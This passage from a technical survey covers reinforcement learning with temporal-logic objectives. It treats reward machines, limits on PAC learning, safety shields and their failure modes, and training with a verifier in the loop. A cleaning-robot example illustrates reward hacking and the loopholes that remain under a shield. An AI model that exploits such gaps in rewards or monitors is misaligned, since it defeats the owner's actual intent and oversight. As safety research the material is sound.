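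Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refuted this with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The neighbouring cell in its row has the label g₀, the neighbouring cell in its column has the label g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula is

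(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

so the agent must end up staying in g₀ or in g₁ and must never enter b. This is easy. The agent goes once and then rests wherever it lands, which succeeds with probability 1.

The automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁. If the designer picks the pair for g₀, the agent has no reason to rest in g₁. When it lands there, it goes again, which takes it into b with probability p and back to the start with probability 1 − p. Its chance x of ending up in g₀ therefore satisfies

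x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

The same calculation for g₁ gives 1/(1 + p). If p is one half, both results are 2/3. Whichever pair the designer picks, the agent enters the forbidden cell in a third of its runs, although it could have avoided the cell every time.

Büchi automata have no bad transitions and no pairs to choose from, but rewarding every accepting transition can still favor the wrong policy. A run is accepted if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often, however far apart they are, while the reward grows with their frequency. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that takes an accepting transition at every step in half its runs and never in the other half. At one point per accepting transition, the second policy averages 0.5 per step and the first only 0.1, even though the first is certain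 to satisfy the formula and the second satisfies it only half the time.

Their fix makes frequency irrelevant. They add an absorbing state, which I'll call the exit. Every accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, and only the exit carries a reward.

A run that takes accepting transitions forever reaches the exit with probability 1, however rare they are. A run that takes only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. The construction uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which is deterministic except for at most one guess about the future. Such automata can express every LTL formula.

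If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right optimum. Otherwise, ζ has to be large enough. Suppose one policy always takes 20 accepting transitions and then fails, while another satisfies the formula in 80% of its runs and takes no accepting transitions in the rest. With ζ at 0.9, the failing policy reaches the exit with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, compared with 0.8 for the better policy, so it ranks higher. The ranking is correct only if ζ exceeds about 0.923. In general, the threshold depends on how many accepting transitions a policy can take before it settles into its final pattern, and on the gap between the best and second-best policies. Both depend on the unknown probabilities.

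Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the probabilities that the learner had found. In one model, the choice of ζ mattered in practice even when the theory permits any value. The agent chooses between a path that has many accepting transitions but ends in failure and a path that has none but ends in success. At low values of ζ, Q-learning rated the two paths equally after 20,000 episodes. Its estimate for the failing path fell to the true value of zero only when ζ was 0.9999, which means that an accepting transition leads to the exit once in 10,000 times.

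### Why no discounted reward is always faithful

Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine with discounted rewards can remove these thresholds, even for a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal". For any machine and discount factor, some transition probabilities make the optimal policy for the reward suboptimal for the formula.

Their proof uses a choice between two actions. The action "direct" leads straight to the goal, and the action "wait" leads to a waiting room. The argument has two steps:

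1. Suppose "direct" always works and nobody ever leaves the waiting room. Only "direct" satisfies the formula, so a faithful machine must give it more reward than "wait", by some margin ε.
2. Now change the probabilities slightly. "Direct" fails occasionally, and the agent in the waiting room has a tiny chance at each step of moving on to the goal. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the only optimal choice. But the agent usually waits so long that discounting makes everything after the waiting room almost worthless. If the changes are small enough, "direct" still earns more.

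The designer has to choose the machine without knowing the probabilities, so the machine can't adapt between the two steps. Extra memory doesn't help either. The proof covers every reward that depends on the run's history, and a similar argument works for safety formulas.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose γ is 0.9, reaching the goal at step k is worth 0.9ᵏ, and the agent has a 0.001 chance of leaving the waiting room at each step. Waiting then has an expected return of about 0.008. A direct route that works only 1% of the time has an expected return of 0.009, so the agent chooses it even though waiting would eventually succeed with certainty.

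### What average rewards can do

If the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, delays do not lower its score. A machine that outputs a reward of 1 at every step after the agent reaches the goal gives each policy an average equal to its probability of reaching the goal. In the example with the bin, the detour averages 1 and the short cut 0.8, so the agent takes the detour, as the owner would want. Alur and colleagues show that this works for every reachability formula, and that a similar machine works for simple safety formulas.

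The formula G F clean, "the floor is clean again and again", poses another obstacle. No reward machine that reads only labels, such as *clean*, and is designed without reference to a particular environment can be faithful in every environment. Suppose one robot is certain to clean the floor once every million steps, forever. Another has a 0.99 probability of keeping the floor clean forever and otherwise breaks down at once. The slow robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.99. But the machine has to give more reward for a floor that is always clean than for one that is always dirty, and the slow robot's floor is almost always dirty. If the gap between cleanings is long enough, the slow robot receives less reward even though it is more likely to satisfy the formula.

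Most owners would choose the diligent robot, so here the reward may match what they want better than the formula does. The theorem concerns faithfulness to the formula, whether or not the formula expresses what the owner wants.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine could succeed if the designer built it for a particular set of states, actions and labels. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it can, for every LTL formula. The machine records every transition the agent has taken in the product and uses this record to identify closed patterns of behaviour that satisfy the formula and that the agent can repeat forever. While the agent follows such a pattern, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step. If the agent departs from it, the machine gives no reward until the agent discovers a new transition.

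The slow robot shows why this doesn't contradict the earlier theorems. A machine that reads only labels receives a long stretch of dirt as input. The new machine also reads states and actions, so it can track that the robot is partway round a loop that includes cleaning, and it rewards the dirty steps too. The impossibility theorem for "eventually reach the goal" doesn't apply either, since it concerns discounted rewards and the new machine uses averages.

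The translation is also robust, meaning that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best probability of satisfying the formula. Its main drawback is memory use. The machine needs a state for every set of transitions the agent might have seen, so its size grows exponentially. If the designer already knows which transitions are possible, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough.

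A faithful reward is useful only if an algorithm can maximise it. The same paper gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and finds a policy with an error of at most 1/k, except with probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every successful round produces an optimal policy. But the algorithm doesn't show when it has reached that round, so a designer who stops after a million rounds has no guarantee about the resulting policy.

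### How many trials a guarantee needs

Researchers use a standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct") for guarantees after finitely many trials. A PAC algorithm takes a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a policy within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

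*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that learning algorithms with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee exist for finitary formulas, whose truth is settled after a fixed number of steps, and for no others. "The bin stays upright for 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬tip and F clean are not. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such algorithm exists for safety and reachability formulas.

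Both proofs compare environments that a learner can't tell apart in time. For example, suppose the robot is in one of two houses, where it must pass the bin on the left or right at every step. In the first house, each pass on the left tips the bin with probability p, and passing on the right is safe. In the second, the sides are reversed. A robot that always takes the safe side satisfies G ¬tip with probability 1, while one that always takes the risky side eventually tips the bin, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. Any policy must use at least one side infinitely often, and that side is risky in one of the houses, so no policy does well in both.

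Until the bin tips, the robot's experience is the same in both houses, and it can only guess which side is safe. After N passes, the chance that it has seen no accident is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 trials miss the fault 99% of the time. To bring the overall chance of a wrong choice down to δ, the robot needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1.6 million trials if p is one in a million, and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of trials is enough for every house. The result holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state without having to travel there first.

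Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to rare faults. If tipping the bin once loses one point and γ is 0.9, a fault with a one-in-a-million chance per step lowers the expected return by at most 0.00001. Both sides then have almost the same expected return, so an algorithm can correctly guarantee a nearly optimal policy even if the robot drives past on the risky side forever. That guarantee doesn't cover the owner's requirement, G ¬tip.

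Yang and colleagues also measured the effect with several published algorithms. In a small environment with the formula "eventually reach h", the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered the probability of the informative transition from 0.1 to 0.001.

These are worst-case results. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms learn well from LTL formulas in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning easier. But good average performance is weaker support for a safety claim, because the faults that defeat the guarantee are too rare to show up in an experiment.

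### What escapes the theorem

Limiting the horizon is the most direct way to recover a guarantee. If the robot has to keep its bin upright for only 1,000 steps, a one-in-a-million fault causes a violation with a probability of about 0.001, so a learner that misses the fault is still within 0.001 of the best policy. However, the owner has to choose the number of steps. The formula also becomes long in plain LTL, where "upright for 100 steps" needs 100 separate terms. Several specification languages have shorter notations for this.

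Another option is to weaken the meaning of the temporal operators. Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL, a discounted logic in which each operator expires after a random number of steps. "Always" then means "until the operator expires", and distant events count for less, much as with discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such logics have PAC algorithms in general, but conjecture that relaxed objectives with a fixed setting, such as Hahn and colleagues' ζ, do. A relaxed objective matches the original formula only if the setting is beyond a threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities, so a guarantee for the relaxed objective may not hold for the original formula.

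Some algorithms offer a best-effort guarantee instead. They run for a set time, then report a policy and a bound on how far its probability of satisfying the formula is from the best possible. The bound is valid, but it may be 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Knowledge about the environment can also restore the full guarantee. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand, the lower bound for the two houses falls to about 1,600 trials, and there are algorithms with PAC guarantees for this case. The figure is hard to justify for a physical robot, whose rarest faults are the hardest to measure.

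For a pure prohibition such as G ¬tip, it can be enough to know which transitions are possible. A designer who knows that passing on the left can tip the bin doesn't need to estimate how often it does. If the right side is safe, the robot can satisfy the formula with certainty by never passing on the left.

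## Blocking unsafe actions during training

A shield blocks any action that would leave the agent unable to guarantee that it satisfies a safety formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields from conventional control software to reinforcement learning. With a shield in place, premise 2 holds in the model from the first step of training, whatever the learner's policy.

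### From a formula to a table of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training starts:

1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton, such as the one with the states "fine" and "broken" for G ¬tip.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, a finite model that records which labels can follow which actions. It leaves out probabilities, rewards and anything else that doesn't affect safety, but it has to include everything that the real environment might do.
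3. Combine the two into a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the possible results. The agent wins if the automaton never reaches "broken".
4. Work backwards from the broken states to find every state from which the environment can force a violation. The remaining states form the winning region.
5. For each state in the winning region, list the actions that keep the agent inside it whatever the environment does.

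Suppose the cleaning robot is heading for a staircase. Its state consists of its distance d from the edge, in cells, and its speed v, from 0 to 3. At each step it can change v by at most 1, and it then moves forward by a number of cells equal to its new speed. Under the formula, d must always be at least 1, because the robot has fallen if d is 0 or less.

The backward computation starts with the states in which the robot has fallen. The first step adds every state from which all choices lead to a fall. Braking is always the best choice, and from speed v it moves the robot v − 1 cells. The first step therefore adds distance 1 at speed 2, and distances 1 and 2 at speed 3.

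The second step adds every state from which all choices lead to a fall or to a state that the first step added. The only such state is distance 3 at speed 3. From there, braking takes the robot to distance 1 at speed 2, and braking again takes it over the edge. The third step adds no states, so the computation stops.

A robot that brakes as hard as it can from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 more cells. It is therefore safe exactly when

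d ≥ 1 + v(v − 1)/2.

The shield is a table of the speeds that the robot may choose next:

| Distance | Now at speed 0 | Now at speed 1 | Now at speed 2 | Now at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | lost | lost |
| 2 or 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | lost |
| 4 to 6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 7 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

Every speed in the table leads to another safe state, so a robot that starts in a safe state never reaches one marked "lost". A monitor that checked only the current distance would not raise an alarm at distance 3 and speed 3, when it is already too late.

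So far, each of the robot's actions has had only one possible result. Now suppose the floor is polished, and the robot may slide one extra cell whenever it moves. A state is lost if, whatever speed the robot chooses, at least one of the two outcomes, sliding or not sliding, leads to a fall or to another lost state. The distance the robot needs stays at 1 cell at speed 1, but rises from 2 to 3 cells at speed 2 and from 4 to 6 at speed 3.

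Some formulas require the shield to remember past actions as well. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and sometimes no water flows out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before the controller may close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

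Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the formula and interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation no matter what the agent did. The proof does not apply if the environment does something the abstraction rules out.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game. But the game can be enormous, because its size multiplies with every moving part of the environment.

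### Filtering choices and correcting them

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Several popular learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add.

A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The agent doesn't need to know that the shield exists, so a designer can attach a post-shield even to a finished policy. During learning, however, replacing an action raises the question of which action should get the credit. Suppose the robot is at distance 4 and speed 3, and chooses to stay at speed 3. The shield makes it brake to speed 2 instead. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the agent's estimate for the action it chose:

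- Give it a penalty, so that the agent learns to avoid it.
- Give it the reward that braking earned. The agent may then come to prefer speed 3 in this state, since choosing it has had the good consequences of braking.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the shield carried out. They also warn that a post-shield can slow exploration by overriding the agent. The agent can reduce this problem by ranking several actions, so the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one.

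Neither kind of shield prevents an algorithm such as Q-learning from finding the best policy. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges on this one. This result holds only if the shield follows a fixed rule and the learner can see the shield's state, such as how long ago the valve last moved.

### Experiments with absolute guarantees

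Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of task. In one, a robot in a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded robots never broke the safety rules and tended to learn faster. An unshielded robot that received a large penalty for breaking them never reached the best score.

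In another task, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car round a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, but the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The water-tank controller also learned faster with a shield. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, scores were about the same with and without the shield.

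Könighofer and colleagues obtained similar results with a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid buildings and a second drone. They computed the shield assuming that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it took many times longer and crashed along the way.

Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends less time on runs that end early in an accident. But they can slow it down, since the agent may learn something useful from unsafe states.

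Shielding has nevertheless seen little use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the expertise and engineering effort needed to build the models. It extends Tempest, a tool that computes shields, for use in ordinary training, and adds small test environments with ready-made models. Large shields are also hard for people to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates decision trees that explain why the shield blocks certain actions. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

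### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield treats every possible accident as certain. Suppose the robot on the polished floor slides in only 1% of its moves and is at distance 5 and speed 3. It falls only if it slides twice in a row while braking, which has a probability of 0.0001, but the absolute shield still counts this state as lost. In many environments every action carries some risk, so an absolute shield would block them all.

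Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare the risk of each action with the lowest risk available. For an action a in state s, let val(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. Let opt(s) be the lowest such value among the actions in s. The shield allows a if

δ · val(s, a) ≤ opt(s),

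where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. Setting δ to 1 leaves only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 allows everything.

A probabilistic model checker computes these risks over a limited number of steps, because over an endless run the probability of a violation is often 1. Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man with a horizon of 10 steps. They first learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. The shield's model contained the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts but not the dots that Pac-Man collects, because the dots don't affect safety. This reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The results are averages over 300 training games:

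| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but Pac-Man still never won in the largest one. The shield looks ten steps ahead, which is too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Computing the largest shield took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

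In a second task, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its runs. It completed 31% when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% when the shield covered eight crossings.

These results show that the shield helped, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety over a whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which an agent has two chances to take an optional 10% risk before facing an unavoidable 10% risk. Either optional risk alone raises the total chance of an accident to 19%. With δ at 0.5, the shield tolerates 20%, so it allows both. An agent that takes both has a 27.1% chance of an accident.

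An absolute limit on the risk of each action has the same weakness. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses four times between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of an accident. With a 10% limit, a shield that assumes the agent will act safely afterwards allows the risky action every time, so the total risk can reach 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, however well it tracks risk, can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every policy that respects the limit. Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor A or floor B with equal probability. On each floor, the robot can take a safe route or a reckless one that always ends in an accident, and the owner accepts a total risk of 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one floor is acceptable, but one that is reckless on both always leads to an accident. The shield can't observe what the robot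 would have done on the other floor, so to guarantee the limit it has to block the reckless route on at least one floor. This interferes with the acceptable policy that is reckless only on that floor.

Their solution is to decide in advance which risks to allow. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the blocked choices that keep the worst-case total risk within the limit. It must not update during an episode, because it could then allow recklessness on whichever floor the lift had reached, and the total risk would again be 100%.

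Heck and colleagues compared shields on a simulated delivery drone, using an agent that maximised its reward and ignored safety. The limit on the probability of a crash was 20%:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 21% |
| Based on δ, comparing risks by subtraction | 24% | 100% |
| Updated after each episode | 16% | 54% |
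| Built beforehand from recorded choices | 20% | 66% |

In many of their tests, the shield based on δ either blocked as much as the absolute shield or did nothing. In a few others, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the new shields did. Jansen and colleagues' original formula has a further problem. When a state s has a risk-free action, opt(s) is 0, so the shield blocks every action with any risk unless δ is 0.

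In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Le Court and colleagues (2025) also give a strict guarantee on total risk during and after training. They add information to the state the agent sees and restrict its actions accordingly. Like Heck and colleagues, they assume the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety.

If the designer doesn't know the environment's dynamics, the shield can learn them from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield continually as the agent gains experience. This creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, because the agent sometimes has to try actions that the current shield would block in order to find out whether they are safe.

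### When the agent can't see its exact state

Looking up the robot's state in a table requires knowing the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that instead tracks the set of states the environment could be in, given everything the agent has done and observed. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result is still winning.

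If the robot near the stairs is moving at speed 2 and its sensor can't distinguish distance 3 from distance 4, it must slow to speed 1, because staying at speed 2 would be safe at distance 4 but not at distance 3. A set of possible states can also be unsafe even if each state in it is safe on its own. For example, if a robot doesn't know which of the two houses described earlier it is in, it has no safe way past the bin.

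This shield needs only a list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. If the rule only forbids certain outcomes, the list can include transitions that never occur, though these make the shield more cautious.

Carr and colleagues tested shielding in six grid tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding moving robots that the agent couldn't always see. They computed each shield within a few minutes. Over 5,000 training episodes, a standard learning algorithm violated the formula in an average of 3,153 without a shield and in none with one. In the obstacle task, an unshielded agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one took about 47 steps to reach the goal.

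Continuous environments pose a different problem because a finite table can't list every possible position and speed. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) study shields that check and adjust actions in these environments, mainly for robots, in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### What a shield does to reward hacking

A shield for G ¬tip prevents the cleaning robot from ever collecting a point by tipping its bin, so the robot can't learn that tipping earns points. A penalty is less direct, because the robot has to tip the bin, perhaps many times, to learn that tipping loses more points than it gains. Shields can also enforce prohibitions that require foresight, such as the one in Osei's cleaning grid against picking up dirt too late to deliver it.

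Most of the experiments above are weak evidence about reward hacking, however, because the reward function already penalised the behaviour that the shield blocked. Pac-Man lost 500 points when a ghost caught it, and the drones received a negative reward for crashing. In reward hacking, the reward function favours the forbidden behaviour.

The best evidence for that case comes from Heck and colleagues' reward-maximising agents. In a larger version of the drone task, with about 87,000 states, the unshielded agent had a 91% probability of crashing. The absolute shield reduced this to zero, but it had to block 84% of the agent's choices. Könighofer and colleagues provide a milder example, in which wind could blow a drone into a building. The unshielded drone learned to take the shortest route through a narrow gap, despite the penalty for crashing. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone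 fly all the way round, which earned less reward. Shields with risk limits of 3% and 5% led to faster learning and more reward than either the zero-risk shield or no shield.

Within the set of allowed actions, the reward stays the same, and so do its other loopholes. Suppose the cleaning robot can also reach into an upright bin, take out a unit of dirt and drop it back in, which earns a point every three steps. Its return is then

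0.9³ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁹ + … = 0.729 / 0.271 ≈ 2.69.

This is less than the 4.26 from tipping but more than the 1.68 from honest cleaning. A shield that enforces G ¬tip never intervenes, so a good learner switches from the best hack to the second-best and leaves the floor dirty.

A shield also can't make the robot clean. F clean is a liveness property, so a robot that stands still never triggers the shield. A shield can, however, keep the agent away from states in which success has become impossible. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination.

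Carr and colleagues prove that such a shield does ensure success if the agent is "fair", meaning that whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also tries every allowed action there infinitely often. An agent that explores at random is fair, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. In one of their tasks, a random agent with a shield reached the goal within the 100-step limit in only 8% of episodes. A trained agent may not be fair. If the robot has learned to take dirt out of its bin and put it back, and no longer explores, it may never try anything else, and the theorem doesn't rule out this kind of reward hack.

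A shield can, however, enforce a deadline. Suppose the floor must be clean at some point within 30 steps. Clearing five units takes 20 steps, so the robot can waste ten. After that, the shield allows only actions that lead to a clean floor in time. But the robot could spend those ten steps tipping and re-collecting five times, and it could resume tipping once it had met the deadline. The owner would still need G ¬tip as a separate requirement.

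### Agents that depend on their shield

An agent trained with a shield may be unsafe without it. A pre-shield keeps the agent from learning what the blocked actions do, so its estimates for them may be meaningless. With a post-shield, the action the agent ranks highest may be one that the shield always replaces. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even if the agent is penalised for unsafe choices, its final policy may still choose unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

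Carr and colleagues measured what happens otherwise. They trained some agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then either switched it off at once or applied it with a gradually falling probability. The table gives the average number of violations across their six tasks:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
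| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield removed most of the agents' dependence on it. But the reward in these tasks penalised violations, so the agents had a reason to stay safe as the shield disappeared. If the reward favours a violation, phasing out the shield could lead the agent to learn it. A cleaning robot that was still learning would eventually tip its bin, receive a point for putting the dirt back, and discover the hack that the shield had blocked.

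Another approach is to block unsafe actions and penalise the attempt. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this in 150 randomly generated grid worlds, running each one ten times with their monitors and ten times without. The monitors blocked every violation, and the agents learned up to 55% faster. While the shield is on, even a small penalty discourages tipping, because a blocked attempt earns no extra points. Once the shield is removed, tipping earns extra points again, so an agent that continues to learn needs a penalty large enough to outweigh them. Mallozzi and colleagues used their monitors only during learning and planned to study using them after learning had ended.

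The simplest reply is to always run the agent with its shield. Once the shield exists, running it need not take much computing power. In Heck and colleagues' tests, even the slowest shield checked about 700 choices per second on one processor core. Some developers of language-model agents also use run-time rules to block certain commands, but these rules act after training, so they don't change what the model has learned to attempt.

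Keeping the shield also means updating its model and giving it reliable information about the current state for as long as the agent is in use. A designer who wants to remove the shield needs a separate proof that the policy is safe without it.

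## Verifying the policy while it is being trained

To get a policy that is provably safe without a shield, a designer can put the verifier inside the training loop:

1. Train a candidate policy.
2. Run a verifier that tries to prove that the candidate satisfies the formula in a model of the environment.
3. If the proof succeeds, stop and keep the policy.
4. If it fails, use the counterexample to change the training, and return to step 1.

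Any policy this loop produces satisfies the formula in the model, however much reward it gives up to do so. But whether the loop ever ends depends largely on how step 4 uses the counterexample. In an early version, *Verification in the Loop* (2021), the verifier computes the set of states that the controller can reach. The method uses this set to measure how far the controller is from meeting its requirement, then adjusts the controller's parameters until the proof succeeds.

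### Bounding a network's output

The policies in this section mostly start out as neural networks that act on continuous measurements, so a verifier can't try every state. Instead, it takes a range of inputs and computes a range that is certain to contain every output the network could produce from them.

A typical unit in a network computes something like y = max(0, 2x − 1). If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The unit replaces negative values with 0, so y lies between 0 and 0.2. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for the output of the whole network.

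These ranges loosen when the verifier chains them over many steps. Suppose the unit is the entire policy, and each step moves the system from x to x − y. A verifier that keeps only the two ranges has to allow for the smallest x together with the largest y, so it concludes that the next x lies between 0.2 and 0.6. But that combination can't occur, because y reaches 0.2 only when x is 0.6. The error grows with every step:

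| Step | True range of x | Range the verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.6 |

If x must never fall below 0.1, this system is safe forever, but the verifier can't prove it beyond the first step.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how a leading verifier keeps its bounds tighter. It bounds each unit with straight lines instead of constants, which preserves the connection between x and y. In the example, y always lies between x − 0.5 and x − 0.4, so the verifier finds the exact range of x − y, from 0.4 to 0.5. In a large network the lines are only approximate, so the verifier also splits the input range wherever its bounds are inconclusive. Splitting the example's input range at 0.5 raises the simple method's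 lower bound after one step from 0.2 to 0.3. The verifier can process tens of thousands of these smaller ranges at once on a graphics processor.

### Trainify: training on a partition

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, avoid bounding the network altogether. Their running example is a car that has to reach a hilltop. Its state is a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. Trainify divides this rectangle into boxes and gives the network the edges of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box. Each round has four stages:

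1. **Training.** An ordinary learning algorithm trains the network. The car itself still moves continuously.
2. **Building a model.** Starting from the initial box, Trainify computes a range that contains every state the car could be in after one step. It adds a transition to each box that overlaps this range, and repeats the calculation for every new box.
3. **Model checking.** A model checker tests the properties on the resulting finite graph.
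4. **Refinement.** If a property fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it fails and resumes training on the finer partition.

If the car starts anywhere in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and the network pushes right with a force of 0.001, then after one step its position lies between 0 and 0.22 and its velocity between about −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper gives a velocity range of −0.0035 to 0.0165, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) The graph includes every transition the car can make, and possibly some it can't, so a property that holds on every path through the graph also holds for the car in the model.

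Splitting a box along every dimension would quickly multiply the number of boxes, so Trainify splits only along dimensions that appear in the formula. For "the car eventually reaches position 0.45", it would split this box into positions 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 and leave the velocity range unchanged.

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on 16 combinations of network and property across six control tasks. The properties included reaching the hilltop, keeping a pendulum within 90 degrees of upright, and keeping a pole balanced on a cart for a fixed number of steps. Trainify proved the property in all 16 cases. They also trained networks conventionally and passed them to Verisig 2.0, a verifier for finished networks, which proved the property in eight cases. This overstates Trainify's advantage, because Verisig didn't support the property in six of the other eight. In simulations, which are a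 fairer comparison, the conventional networks violated their property in three of the 16 cases and Trainify's networks in none.

The extra training time varied. A round of training took 306 seconds instead of 297 for the smaller car network, but 402 instead of 217 for a cart on a spring. Verification took between 1.2 seconds and 54 minutes per round. Verification time hardly depended on the size of the network, because Trainify only has to look up one action per box. When the car's network grew from 16 to 200 units per layer, Trainify's verification time for the hilltop property rose from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 46 to 3,709. The guarantee did little to reduce reward. In ten comparisons, Trainify's networks earned slightly more than the conventional ones in four, the same in four and slightly less in two.

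However, refinement gives the network a more detailed view of the state without changing the reward. That helps if the policy fails because the boxes are too coarse, but not if the reward favours the violation. The tipping robot would fail the check in every round, so the owner would never get a verified robot.

### REVEL: a network paired with a simpler policy

Trainify doesn't limit the number of accidents during training. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) describe REVEL, which keeps every policy safe from the first step. They couldn't verify a neural network in each round because the best tools of the time failed to verify even one network from their tasks within half an hour.

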